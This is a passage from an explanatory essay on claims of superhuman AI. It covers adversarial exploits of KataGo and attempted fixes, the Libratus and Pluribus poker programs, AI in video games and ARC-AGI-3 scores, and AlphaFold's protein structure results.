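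They repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and got an adversary with a deeper strategy, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions a move, which could take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

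The adversary plays terrible Go, and amateurs beat it. Yet the Elo formula turns its 97.3% score against KataGo into a lead of about 620 points, when it belongs below ordinary club players. A single rating can't describe these results because it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will probably beat C. People make the same assumption when they call a program superhuman because it beat another program that beats people.

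People can copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. Other players have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

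In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary had stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the whole board differently. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research non-profit FAR.AI, adds a result for a deeper search.

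| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same defence with more positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
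| Nine rounds, attacker trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained afresh | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row pairs a program with an attacker trained against it, so the rows don't form a simple ranking. The defences made attacks harder. When the defender searched 4,096 positions, the fresh attacker in the nine-round experiment won almost no games, while the original adversary had won nearly every game against the undefended KataGo at that setting. But every defended program could still be exploited, mostly by variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason.

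The vision transformer's failure suggests that the network's design is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since a program that meets only opponents like itself may never explore certain kinds of position. A discussion of *Beyond the Board* similarly attributes the problem to the rarity of rings in self-play, which leaves the network too few examples to learn from. The program can play a practically unlimited number of games, but its own moves determine which positions occur in them. Training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft II, might help, though it requires more computing power.

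Whether KataGo is superhuman therefore depends on what its opponent knows. Shin needed a two-stone head start to beat it with normal strong play in 2026, while Pelrine could use a trick to beat an earlier version even after giving it nine stones. The claim that KataGo was better than the best humans held against players who hadn't seen the trick, and until 2022 it had played only against them.

Human champions might have hidden weaknesses too, and no attacker can play millions of games against a frozen copy of Shin to find them. But people recover from this particular weakness much more easily than KataGo does. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can learn the defence from a simple explanation, and that variations on the ring make little difference to a human. KataGo trained on many examples and still failed when the ring had a slightly different shape. This failure to generalise within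 the one game it was built for is better evidence about general capability than the win rates are. It also means that even a high average score is a poor guide to how a system will behave when somebody is trying to make it fail.

### Strong play and perfect play

A program can also be far better than people and still far from perfect. Perfect play means choosing an optimal move in every legal position, and researchers can check it only in games with an exact solver. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained their own programs with AlphaZero's method on two such games and compared each move with a solver's.

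In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. Over 60 games of self-play, the program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, but every game contained at least one mistake, and the first usually came in the opening moves. In positions reached by random moves, the program matched the solver only 59% of the time. The solver prefers quicker wins, so some of the mismatches may have been winning moves that took longer. Others were real errors, since the game traced in detail swung between won, drawn and lost positions.

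Chomp is played on a grid of squares. Each player in turn picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On square boards, a player can win simply by leaving only the top row and the left column, then copying the opponent's moves on the other side. The program played perfectly in the square-board games that the researchers examined. On a 10×11 board, where copying doesn't work, it matched the solver on only 47% of the moves that could be checked.

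Kong and colleagues then used the solver's moves as extra training targets. With these targets, the network played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 Chomp board. It could evidently learn the right moves there, but self-play had failed to find them. In Connect Four, the extra targets raised the match rate to 85% but still produced no perfect game. The researchers tested their own programs, not DeepMind's, and longer training might have closed some of the gap. The study shows that self-play can settle into strong but flawed play. It doesn't measure how large the flaws are in AlphaZero or KataGo.

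Nobody can run the same check on full-size Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Wang and colleagues call optimal play intractable in a game this complex. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) explains that proving perfect play gives Black a three-point margin on some board requires showing that Black can always win when White receives 2.5 bonus points, and that White can always win with 3.5.

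KataGo's own analysis suggests there is still room for improvement even on small boards. Its developers publish large collections of evaluated openings for 9×9 Go, which has less than a quarter as many points as the full board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the lines KataGo rated as draws stayed stable between the 2024 and 2026 editions, but that KataGo's evaluations of some other variations changed a lot.

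## Poker and video games: hidden information and unfamiliar rules

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board, but people making practical decisions usually lack some of the relevant information. A negotiator doesn't know the other side's lowest acceptable price, and a doctor has to infer a disease from its symptoms. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quotes Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, making this objection: "Most real-world strategic interactions involve hidden information". Brown thought that most AI researchers had neglected the problem. He and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, had already made some progress on it with a program that beat top professionals at poker, where players hold cards that their opponents can't see.

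### Why looking ahead is not enough

The kind of search chess engines use fails in poker because a poker position has no fixed value. A bet's value depends on how the opponent interprets it, which depends on how the bettor would have played with other cards.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program assumes its opponent will choose each option a third of the time. If it looks one move ahead, rock, paper and scissors all have an average payoff of zero, so it may as well always play rock. An opponent who notices will switch to paper and win every round.

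If a poker player makes large bets only with excellent cards, opponents will fold each time, and if the player bluffs constantly, they will call. A good strategy therefore assigns a probability to each action, and the right probabilities for one hand depend on what the player would do with all the other possible hands.

Poker programs usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium for rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses at random, picking each option a third of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, one player's winnings are the other's losses. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players swap seats.

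### Learning from regret

The standard way to find such strategies in poker is counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play. For each possible action, the program keeps a running total of regret, meaning how much more it would have earned by taking that action.

Suppose the program plays rock and loses to paper, for a payoff of −1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. Under a rule called regret matching, the program picks each action next time with probability proportional to its positive regret. It therefore plays paper with probability 1/3, scissors with probability 2/3 and rock with probability 0.

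If it then plays scissors and loses to rock, the new round adds 1 to the regret for rock and 2 to the regret for paper. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, which gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. In general, after *T* rounds:

regret of *a* = Σ (payoff *a* would have earned in round *t* − payoff earned in round *t*)

next probability of *a* = max(regret of *a*, 0) / Σ max(regret of each action, 0)

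The probabilities for any one round can be lopsided. But when two copies of the program follow the rule for many rounds, the average of the strategies they have used approaches the equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm's poker programs use a slightly different version, which compares each action's payoff with the average payoff of the program's current mix of actions.

Poker involves a series of decisions, so the program keeps separate regrets for each kind of situation. It plays a simulated hand against copies of itself, goes back over one player's decisions, and calculates what the alternatives would have earned. Because its opponents are copies, it can compute how they would have responded. This gives it far more feedback from each hand than a human player gets, since a person who folds never finds out what would have happened after a raise.

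### Libratus: two players

Brown and Sandholm (2017) used this method in Libratus, which played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a computer to go through even once. Libratus therefore started from a simplified game with fewer bet sizes, in which similar hands shared a strategy. On the third of the four betting rounds, for example, it sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups.

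This gave Libratus a detailed plan for the early rounds and a rough one for the rest. During a match, it calculated a finer strategy for the remainder of each hand, under constraints designed to stop the opponent from gaining by the change. Overnight, it calculated proper responses to bet sizes that the professionals often used but that it had handled only approximately, fixing about three such gaps a day. The professionals' bets guided which gaps it fixed, but the fixes would have worked against other opponents too.

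In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game and beat each of them. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Libratus won an average of 147 of these units per hand. With a big blind of $100, this comes to about $1.76 million in chips, consistent with the $1.7 million lead that Quanta Magazine reports.

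### Pluribus: six players

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played the six-player game. It also calculated a rough strategy in advance and refined it during play. To avoid the rock-paper-scissors mistake, its search let every player choose among four ways to continue: the advance strategy, and three versions of it biased toward folding, calling or raising. Before acting, it worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets wouldn't reveal its cards.

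The researchers tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, it played five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which couldn't collude.

| Match | Hands | Program's winnings per hand (thousandths of a big blind) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
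| Libratus against one professional at a time | 120,000 | 147 | Not given | 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

The p-value is the probability that a program with no real advantage would do at least this well by luck. The p-value for Libratus is based on the assumption that the hands were independent, which isn't quite right because both sides adapted during the match. Even so, Brown and Sandholm were justified in calling the victory unambiguous.

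The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its standard error gives a 95% range from about −1 to 97, so its advantage could have been negligible or twice the estimate, even after the researchers used a statistical technique to remove some of the luck from its results. They couldn't apply the technique to the humans, whose individual results were too noisy to interpret. Pluribus was therefore probably better than the professionals as a group, but one of them may have been as good. Sandholm's statement, published by Carnegie Mellon University, that Pluribus "achieved superhuman performance" is slightly stronger than this evidence supports.

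Pluribus also needed remarkably little computing power. Working out its strategy in advance took 12,400 core hours, or eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. It played on two processors. Libratus had used 100 during its matches, and PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017) reports that Libratus ran on Bridges, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh. Pluribus needed less computing partly because its training gave more weight to recent rounds. With the ordinary method, the influence of the first, random round after *T* rounds is 1/*T*. In Pluribus's early training it was 2/(*T*² + *T*), which after 1,000 rounds is 0.0002% instead of 0.1%.

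### What theory guarantees

In two-player poker, the average strategy from regret minimisation provably approaches a Nash equilibrium, and a player who follows an equilibrium can't lose on average. With six players, the method may not approach an equilibrium, and following one may not protect a player from losing, because the others may be following a different equilibrium.

Brown and Sandholm explain the second problem with a game in which several lemonade sellers choose places on a ring, each trying to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each seller works out an arrangement alone and takes a place in it, the sellers probably won't end up evenly spaced. In six-player poker, the method still guarantees that a player's average result in training will, in the long run, match that of the best single fixed strategy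 in hindsight. That guarantee is little help in predicting how the player will do against professionals.

Even the two-player guarantee applies only to an exact solution of the full game, which Libratus didn't have. The researchers could measure how much a perfect opponent would win from it, but only in much smaller versions of poker. In those versions, recalculating the strategy late in a hand, with the safeguards in place, reduced that amount by a factor of at least four. Nobody could run this check on the full game, so Libratus may have had weaknesses that the four professionals didn't find in 20 days.

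Pluribus did well even though it had no theoretical guarantee of doing so. The lack of such a guarantee is therefore a poor reason to expect a method to fail, but it does justify testing the method against opponents who are trying to break it.

### What poker still provides

Self-play also works in poker, where players can't see each other's cards. But poker's hidden information is very easy to model. An opponent's two cards are one of 1,326 possible pairs from a full deck, and a program can calculate the probability of each. A company negotiating a merger couldn't list everything the other side might know, let alone assign reliable probabilities.

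Poker also has exact payoffs and known rules, and a computer can deal as many hands as it needs. Quanta Magazine quotes Chelsea Finn, who was then working on robots at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that the successes in games had all come "in settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". That was true of both Libratus and AlphaZero. Hidden information made the calculation harder, but feedback was as easy to get as in AlphaZero's games.

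Brown and Sandholm argue that their techniques are largely independent of poker and could apply to business strategy, cybersecurity and military problems. They may be right, but they tested the techniques only on poker, and both had a financial interest in the company that licensed the technology. Their programs added to human knowledge of poker. *AI Finds A Way* notes that Libratus made aggressive bets far larger than the pot, which top players didn't use at the time. Pluribus's play matched the professional view that most players shouldn't enter a hand by only matching the big blind, but it often started a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous one, which is conventionally considered a mistake.

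### Dota 2, StarCraft II and Diplomacy

Popular video games combine hidden information with thousands of rapid decisions. In StarCraft II, players build armies and can see only the areas near their own units and buildings. When Quanta Magazine wrote about the game in early 2018, AI could not yet compete with its top players. Within a year, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals. In 2019, playing with a limited camera view and a cap on how fast it could act, it reached Grandmaster level. It placed above 99.8% of ranked human players, so some people still ranked higher.

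OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. It beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and later won more than 99% of several thousand games against the public. These games allowed only 17 of the more than 100 characters in Dota 2, so they did not test whether the program could play the full game.

*AI Finds A Way* counts the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs among the examples of superhuman performance in games. Brown and Sandholm observe that people learned to beat both programs as they gained experience against them, so the disagreement is partly about how long a lead has to last. Brown and Sandholm suggest this happened because the training methods, unlike regret minimisation in a two-player game, weren't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Reflexes also complicate the comparison, because a program that makes as many actions per minute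 as a professional can still place each one more precisely and so win fights without a better plan.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. It combined a language model with a planning system, and its developers trained it on records of human games. In 40 fast online league games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Cicero was not superhuman, since other players in that league did better. The result is interesting because Diplomacy players need allies, and a strategy that works among copies of a program may make no sense to a human partner.

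### Games without instructions

Each of these systems trained extensively on the game it was tested on. In NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that AI remains poor at games it hasn't seen. Programs trained by trial and error become experts in the exact situations they practised, but changing the colours or positions on the screen can ruin their play. Planning programs are more flexible, but they need a fast and accurate simulator. Language models do well at some famous games, often with help from software built for those games.

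Some early evidence of transfer between games came from IMPALA, a 2018 DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels. Quanta Magazine reports that practice at one game seemed to improve its play in others, but IMPALA had trained on all of them. Togelius and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a program should learn an unfamiliar game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. They judge that this is far beyond current systems.

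ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests part of this ability with small, turn-based puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players receive no instructions, so they have to try actions, infer the rules, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge. People solved every game, though individual testers may not have solved them all.

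The score depends on how few actions a system uses. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human standard for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 100%

A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. The Foundation planned to stop models at five times the human count, so the lowest score for a completed level would be 4%. A total below 1% therefore means the model failed to complete most levels.

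All the leading models were in that position in March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. An experiment with Duke University supported the argument of Togelius and colleagues. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with software that people had written for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same kind of help.

Scores then rose very quickly. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the same standard conditions. If Astra had finished every level with equal efficiency, this score would mean it needed about 26% more actions than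 the human standard.

### Two scores for one model

On the same day, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for Astra. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

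| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The figure for no reasoning effort comes from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra did better with a good memory and no extra reasoning than with a poor memory and maximum reasoning. The better memory also made Astra cheaper to run, because it used fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

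OpenAI had complained about the standard conditions before Astra appeared. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% overall with OpenAI's settings. That is almost five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI says the score tripled, so it probably used a different baseline.

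François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of the complaint. He ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies uneven.

The 62.7% figure is better for measuring progress since March. Some reports, including TNW's first article, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those two results differ in both model and harness. The 99.9% figure is still reasonable for comparisons with people, who also remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

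Neither figure can establish superhuman performance. Beating the human standard earns no extra credit, and that standard comes from people playing each game for the first time. ARC Prize reports separately that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. That puts it ahead of a typical beginner but does not show how it compares with someone who has practised. The action count also leaves out computation, so a model can think before each move for as long as its budget allows without raising the count.

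### How unfamiliar the games were

The companies may also have trained their models for this kind of puzzle. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the test games. ARC Prize, however, attributes the gain in Opus 5 to better reasoning. It also reports that Astra wrote out the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan.

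Results from Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, fit that explanation. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning's tests can't show what data Anthropic used, and they don't cover Astra, which came out later and had at least as much opportunity for such practice.

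Training of this kind would make the scores weaker, but still useful, evidence of general capability. The models still had to infer the rules of games they hadn't seen, and in March they almost always failed. A system that has learned to approach small puzzle games in general has a broader skill than AlphaZero, which needed millions of matches to learn each new game.

The results are evidence against the blanket claim that AI can't play a new game. They don't show whether AI can pass the harder test that Togelius and colleagues proposed, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are small, turn-based and take far less than tens of hours to play. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed, which is much longer, but that game came out in 2004 and many guides to it are available online.

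## Protein structure prediction: learning from stored experiments

A Go program can generate new training data by playing more games, but new data on the shapes of proteins comes from laboratory experiments that take months or years. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes far more accurately than any earlier program, and often about as accurately as an experiment could measure them.

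Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and they carry out many of the functions of living cells. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, helps determine the shape the chain folds into, which affects what the protein does. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains that myoglobin's shape creates a pocket for an iron-containing molecule, which binds the oxygen. Biologists know billions of sequences but have measured only a small fraction of the shapes. Structure prediction means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence.

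### Why simulation was not enough

In principle, a computer could simulate the forces between the atoms until the chain folded. With a fast and accurate simulator, a program could have practised on any number of invented sequences, much as AlphaZero practised on millions of games. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), this approach struggled even with proteins of moderate size because the calculations take too long, the physical models aren't accurate enough, and a protein's stability depends on its surroundings. *Starting at Go* says that by about 2010 researchers had begun turning to statistics about evolution instead.

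There was no quick checker either, because nobody can be sure that a predicted shape is right until someone has measured the real protein.

### What the feedback cost

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades. To add a structure by the traditional method, researchers purify the protein, find conditions in which it forms crystals, and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays.

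Jumper and colleagues write that the archive holds structures for about 100,000 different proteins, and that each structure took months to years of work. If the average was between six months and two years, the archive represents roughly 50,000 to 200,000 years of work, not counting failed attempts. By comparison, training one copy of the AlphaFold 2 network took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, or roughly four years on a single core.

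Once the archive existed, a computer could get feedback on a prediction by comparing it with a measured structure. This took very little computation and could be repeated as often as the training required. The measurements themselves were very expensive to make, but DeepMind didn't have to pay for them, because scientists had made them for other purposes and published them. A field without such an archive would first have to build one.

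The archive also made a fair test possible. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories are about to solve and release only the sequences (CASP, 2026). Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. No entrant can have trained on the answers, a stronger guarantee than most AI benchmarks offer. The contest contributed little training data, though, because its first sixteen rounds produced only about 1,300 targets.

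### How AlphaFold 2 finds a shape

Evolution leaves clues about which parts of a protein touch. Suppose that two amino acids sit far apart in the chain but next to each other in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and one with a negative charge. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the two will repel each other and the protein may fold badly, unless a second mutation reverses the other charge too. Across many species, the two positions will therefore tend to change together. AlphaFold 2 uses such patterns in roughly five steps:

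1. It searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up, so that each column shows the same position in different versions of the protein.
2. A neural network looks for relationships between the columns and builds a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. This table comes to hold information about how the two positions lie relative to each other.
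3. The network makes the entries consistent. If A is 5 units from B and B is 6 units from C, then A can't be more than 11 units from C. The network repeatedly updates each pair using the two other sides of such triangles.
4. Another part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and rotates each one until they form a structure.
5. The program feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it.

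In training, the main error measure compares the predicted atoms with the measured ones. It lines up the two structures on one amino acid at a time and checks how far every atom is from its correct place:

error = average over all *k* and *i* of min(distance of atom *i* from its true position when aligned on amino acid *k*, cap)

The cap stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total error. Training adjusts the network to reduce this error. The error covers every atom, so a single measured structure provides much more feedback than a win or loss in Go.

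Jumper and colleagues also used a step a little like self-play. A trained network predicted shapes for about 350,000 sequences, most of them with no measured structure. The researchers kept the predictions in which the network was most confident, then trained a new network, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the archive. This improved accuracy considerably, although the design already worked well with measured structures alone. But the predictions had no independent check comparable to the rules of Go, which determine who won a finished game, because the network had learned to estimate its confidence from the same archive of experiments.

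AlphaFold 2's other large stock of data was protein sequences, and one of the databases it searches contains 2.2 billion of them. Its accuracy drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, but having more than about 100 adds little accuracy.

### The contest results

CASP's main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors place the predicted structure over the measured one and count how many amino acids are close to their correct positions:

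GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (Å) of the right place, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If 70% of a protein's amino acids are within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 89.5.

The first AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, an entirely new design, won CASP14 in 2020 with a median GDT score of 92.4, according to *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*. CASP ranks groups by the sum of their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's result is above the average for each target. The 2018 totals come from *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the 2020 totals from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, and the error figures from Jumper and colleagues.

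| Contest | Measure | AlphaFold | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP13, 2018 | Summed z-scores, targets without a usable template | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| CASP14, 2020 | Summed z-scores | 244.0 | 92.1 |
| CASP14, 2020 | Median error, protein backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| CASP14, 2020 | Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

The z-score totals for the two years aren't comparable, because they depend on the number of targets and on how well the other entrants did. The errors in ångströms are easier to interpret. AlphaFold 2's typical backbone error was less than the width of a carbon atom, and its closest rival's was twice that width.

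Jumper and colleagues repeated the test on 3,144 protein chains that entered the archive after the training data ended and had no close relative in that data. The median error was 1.46 Å, higher than at CASP partly because they scored whole chains. CASP scores the sections of a protein separately, so errors in how the sections fit together count for less. The result makes it unlikely that AlphaFold 2 did well at CASP only because the contest's targets happened to suit it.

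Since then, scores for single proteins have hardly moved. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report almost no gain between 2022 and 2024. They think most predictions already match experiments to within experimental uncertainty. The contest organisers therefore have a reasonable estimate of the remaining room for improvement, which is close to zero for a typical single protein. In most domains where people argue about how much room remains, nobody can measure it.

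### Superhuman compared with whom

Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold as superhuman in their grid, but AlphaFold didn't beat people at a task they had been doing unaided. Its rivals at CASP were research groups using computer programs, and nobody predicts the positions of thousands of atoms in their head. The closest human competitors are perhaps the players of Foldit, an online game in which people fold proteins on a screen, but they too use software that scores each shape and adjusts the details.

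Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that for much of CASP's history, groups whose experts also used their own judgement did better than programs that ran alone. In 2024 an automatic server produced the best results for single proteins. Experts may still improve predictions for harder targets. Kagaya, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) report in *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* that their group ranked first on protein complexes, which consist of several chains, after adjusting its predictions by hand using published research. The group also combined several AI models and searched a larger sequence database, so it isn't clear how much the manual changes helped.

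AlphaFold can also be compared with laboratory experiments. It can't score better than an experiment at CASP, because the experiment defines the right answer. It can still help correct measured structures, and in 2024 an assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to three of them. Its main advantage over the laboratory is speed, since it can predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute of computing.

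This complicates the objection in *ai is not normal technology* to Narayanan and Kapoor's speed explanation. The essay says people plateaued at about 40% accuracy in protein structure prediction, while AlphaFold reached about 90%. The 40% figure must refer to what people achieved with earlier programs. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports accuracy of up to 60% for previous systems, including the first AlphaFold.

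The essay is right that faster calculation doesn't explain AlphaFold 2's lead over other programs, which also ran on fast computers. DeepMind's gain came from a better way of learning from sequences and structures. But this can't refute the claim that machines beat people because they calculate faster, since AlphaFold 2 beat other programs, not unaided people. A person who tried to compare thousands of sequences column by column would certainly be held back by speed.

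Protein structure prediction is better evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that few tasks outside games leave much room to improve on human performance. Specialists had worked on the problem for 50 years, and their results were still far from the best possible.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 2 was designed for proteins, mostly one chain at a time. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes a successor that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 processes related sequences much less than AlphaFold 2 did. A diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use, also replaces the step that moved amino acids around. During training, random noise is added to the positions of the atoms, and the network learns to recover the original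 positions. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise in stages.

This method can handle almost any kind of molecule without special rules for each. On a test set of 428 proteins bound to small molecules, AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed standard programs for predicting how a molecule fits into a protein, even though only those programs received information from the measured structure.

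AlphaFold 3 is still a narrow system, though broader than its predecessor. When Abramson and colleagues trained it on several kinds of molecule, some abilities peaked early and then declined, probably because the network had begun to memorise the few examples available, while others still needed more training. They therefore had to adjust how often each kind of example appeared.

### What it predicts badly

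The 2024 CASP16 results show how much accuracy varies with the task. The figure below for protein complexes comes from *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, and the others come from Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median of the best GDT_TS scores above 90 |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half to high accuracy |
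| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor scores on 3 of 8 targets, even for the group that stood out |
| RNA | Almost all predictions poor unless a similar structure was known |
| Position of a small molecule in a protein | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å, with many large failures |
| Strength of binding | Rank correlation of 0.42 with the measured order |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | High accuracy on a previously unknown shape for 1 of 10 targets |

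With a rank correlation of 0.42 on the measure used here, a program given two compounds would pick the stronger binder about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the groups the measured structures didn't improve this, so knowing exactly how a molecule sits in a protein evidently isn't enough to predict how strongly it binds.

Many of the failures follow from gaps in the data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think RNA is hard mainly because the archive contains far fewer RNA structures, with only 116 RNA-only entries added in 2024. Antibodies are hard, probably because an antibody and its target haven't evolved together, so their sequences contain no matching changes. Abramson and colleagues argue, however, that the missing evolutionary information is no great obstacle. AlphaFold 3 did improve antibody predictions, but its results kept getting better as it made more attempts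 per target, up to 1,000, and CASP still described antibody-target complexes as a major failure area in 2026.

Proteins bend and switch between shapes as they work, but most entries in the archive show a single static shape, and AlphaFold 3 shares this limitation. The protein cereblon, for example, is open on its own and closes when it binds certain molecules, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both situations. Some stretches of protein are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape. For these, AlphaFold 3 sometimes produces a plausible but spurious shape, though it usually marks the structure as very uncertain. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) add in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* that predicting the effect of mutations remains difficult, which matters for anyone studying inherited disease.

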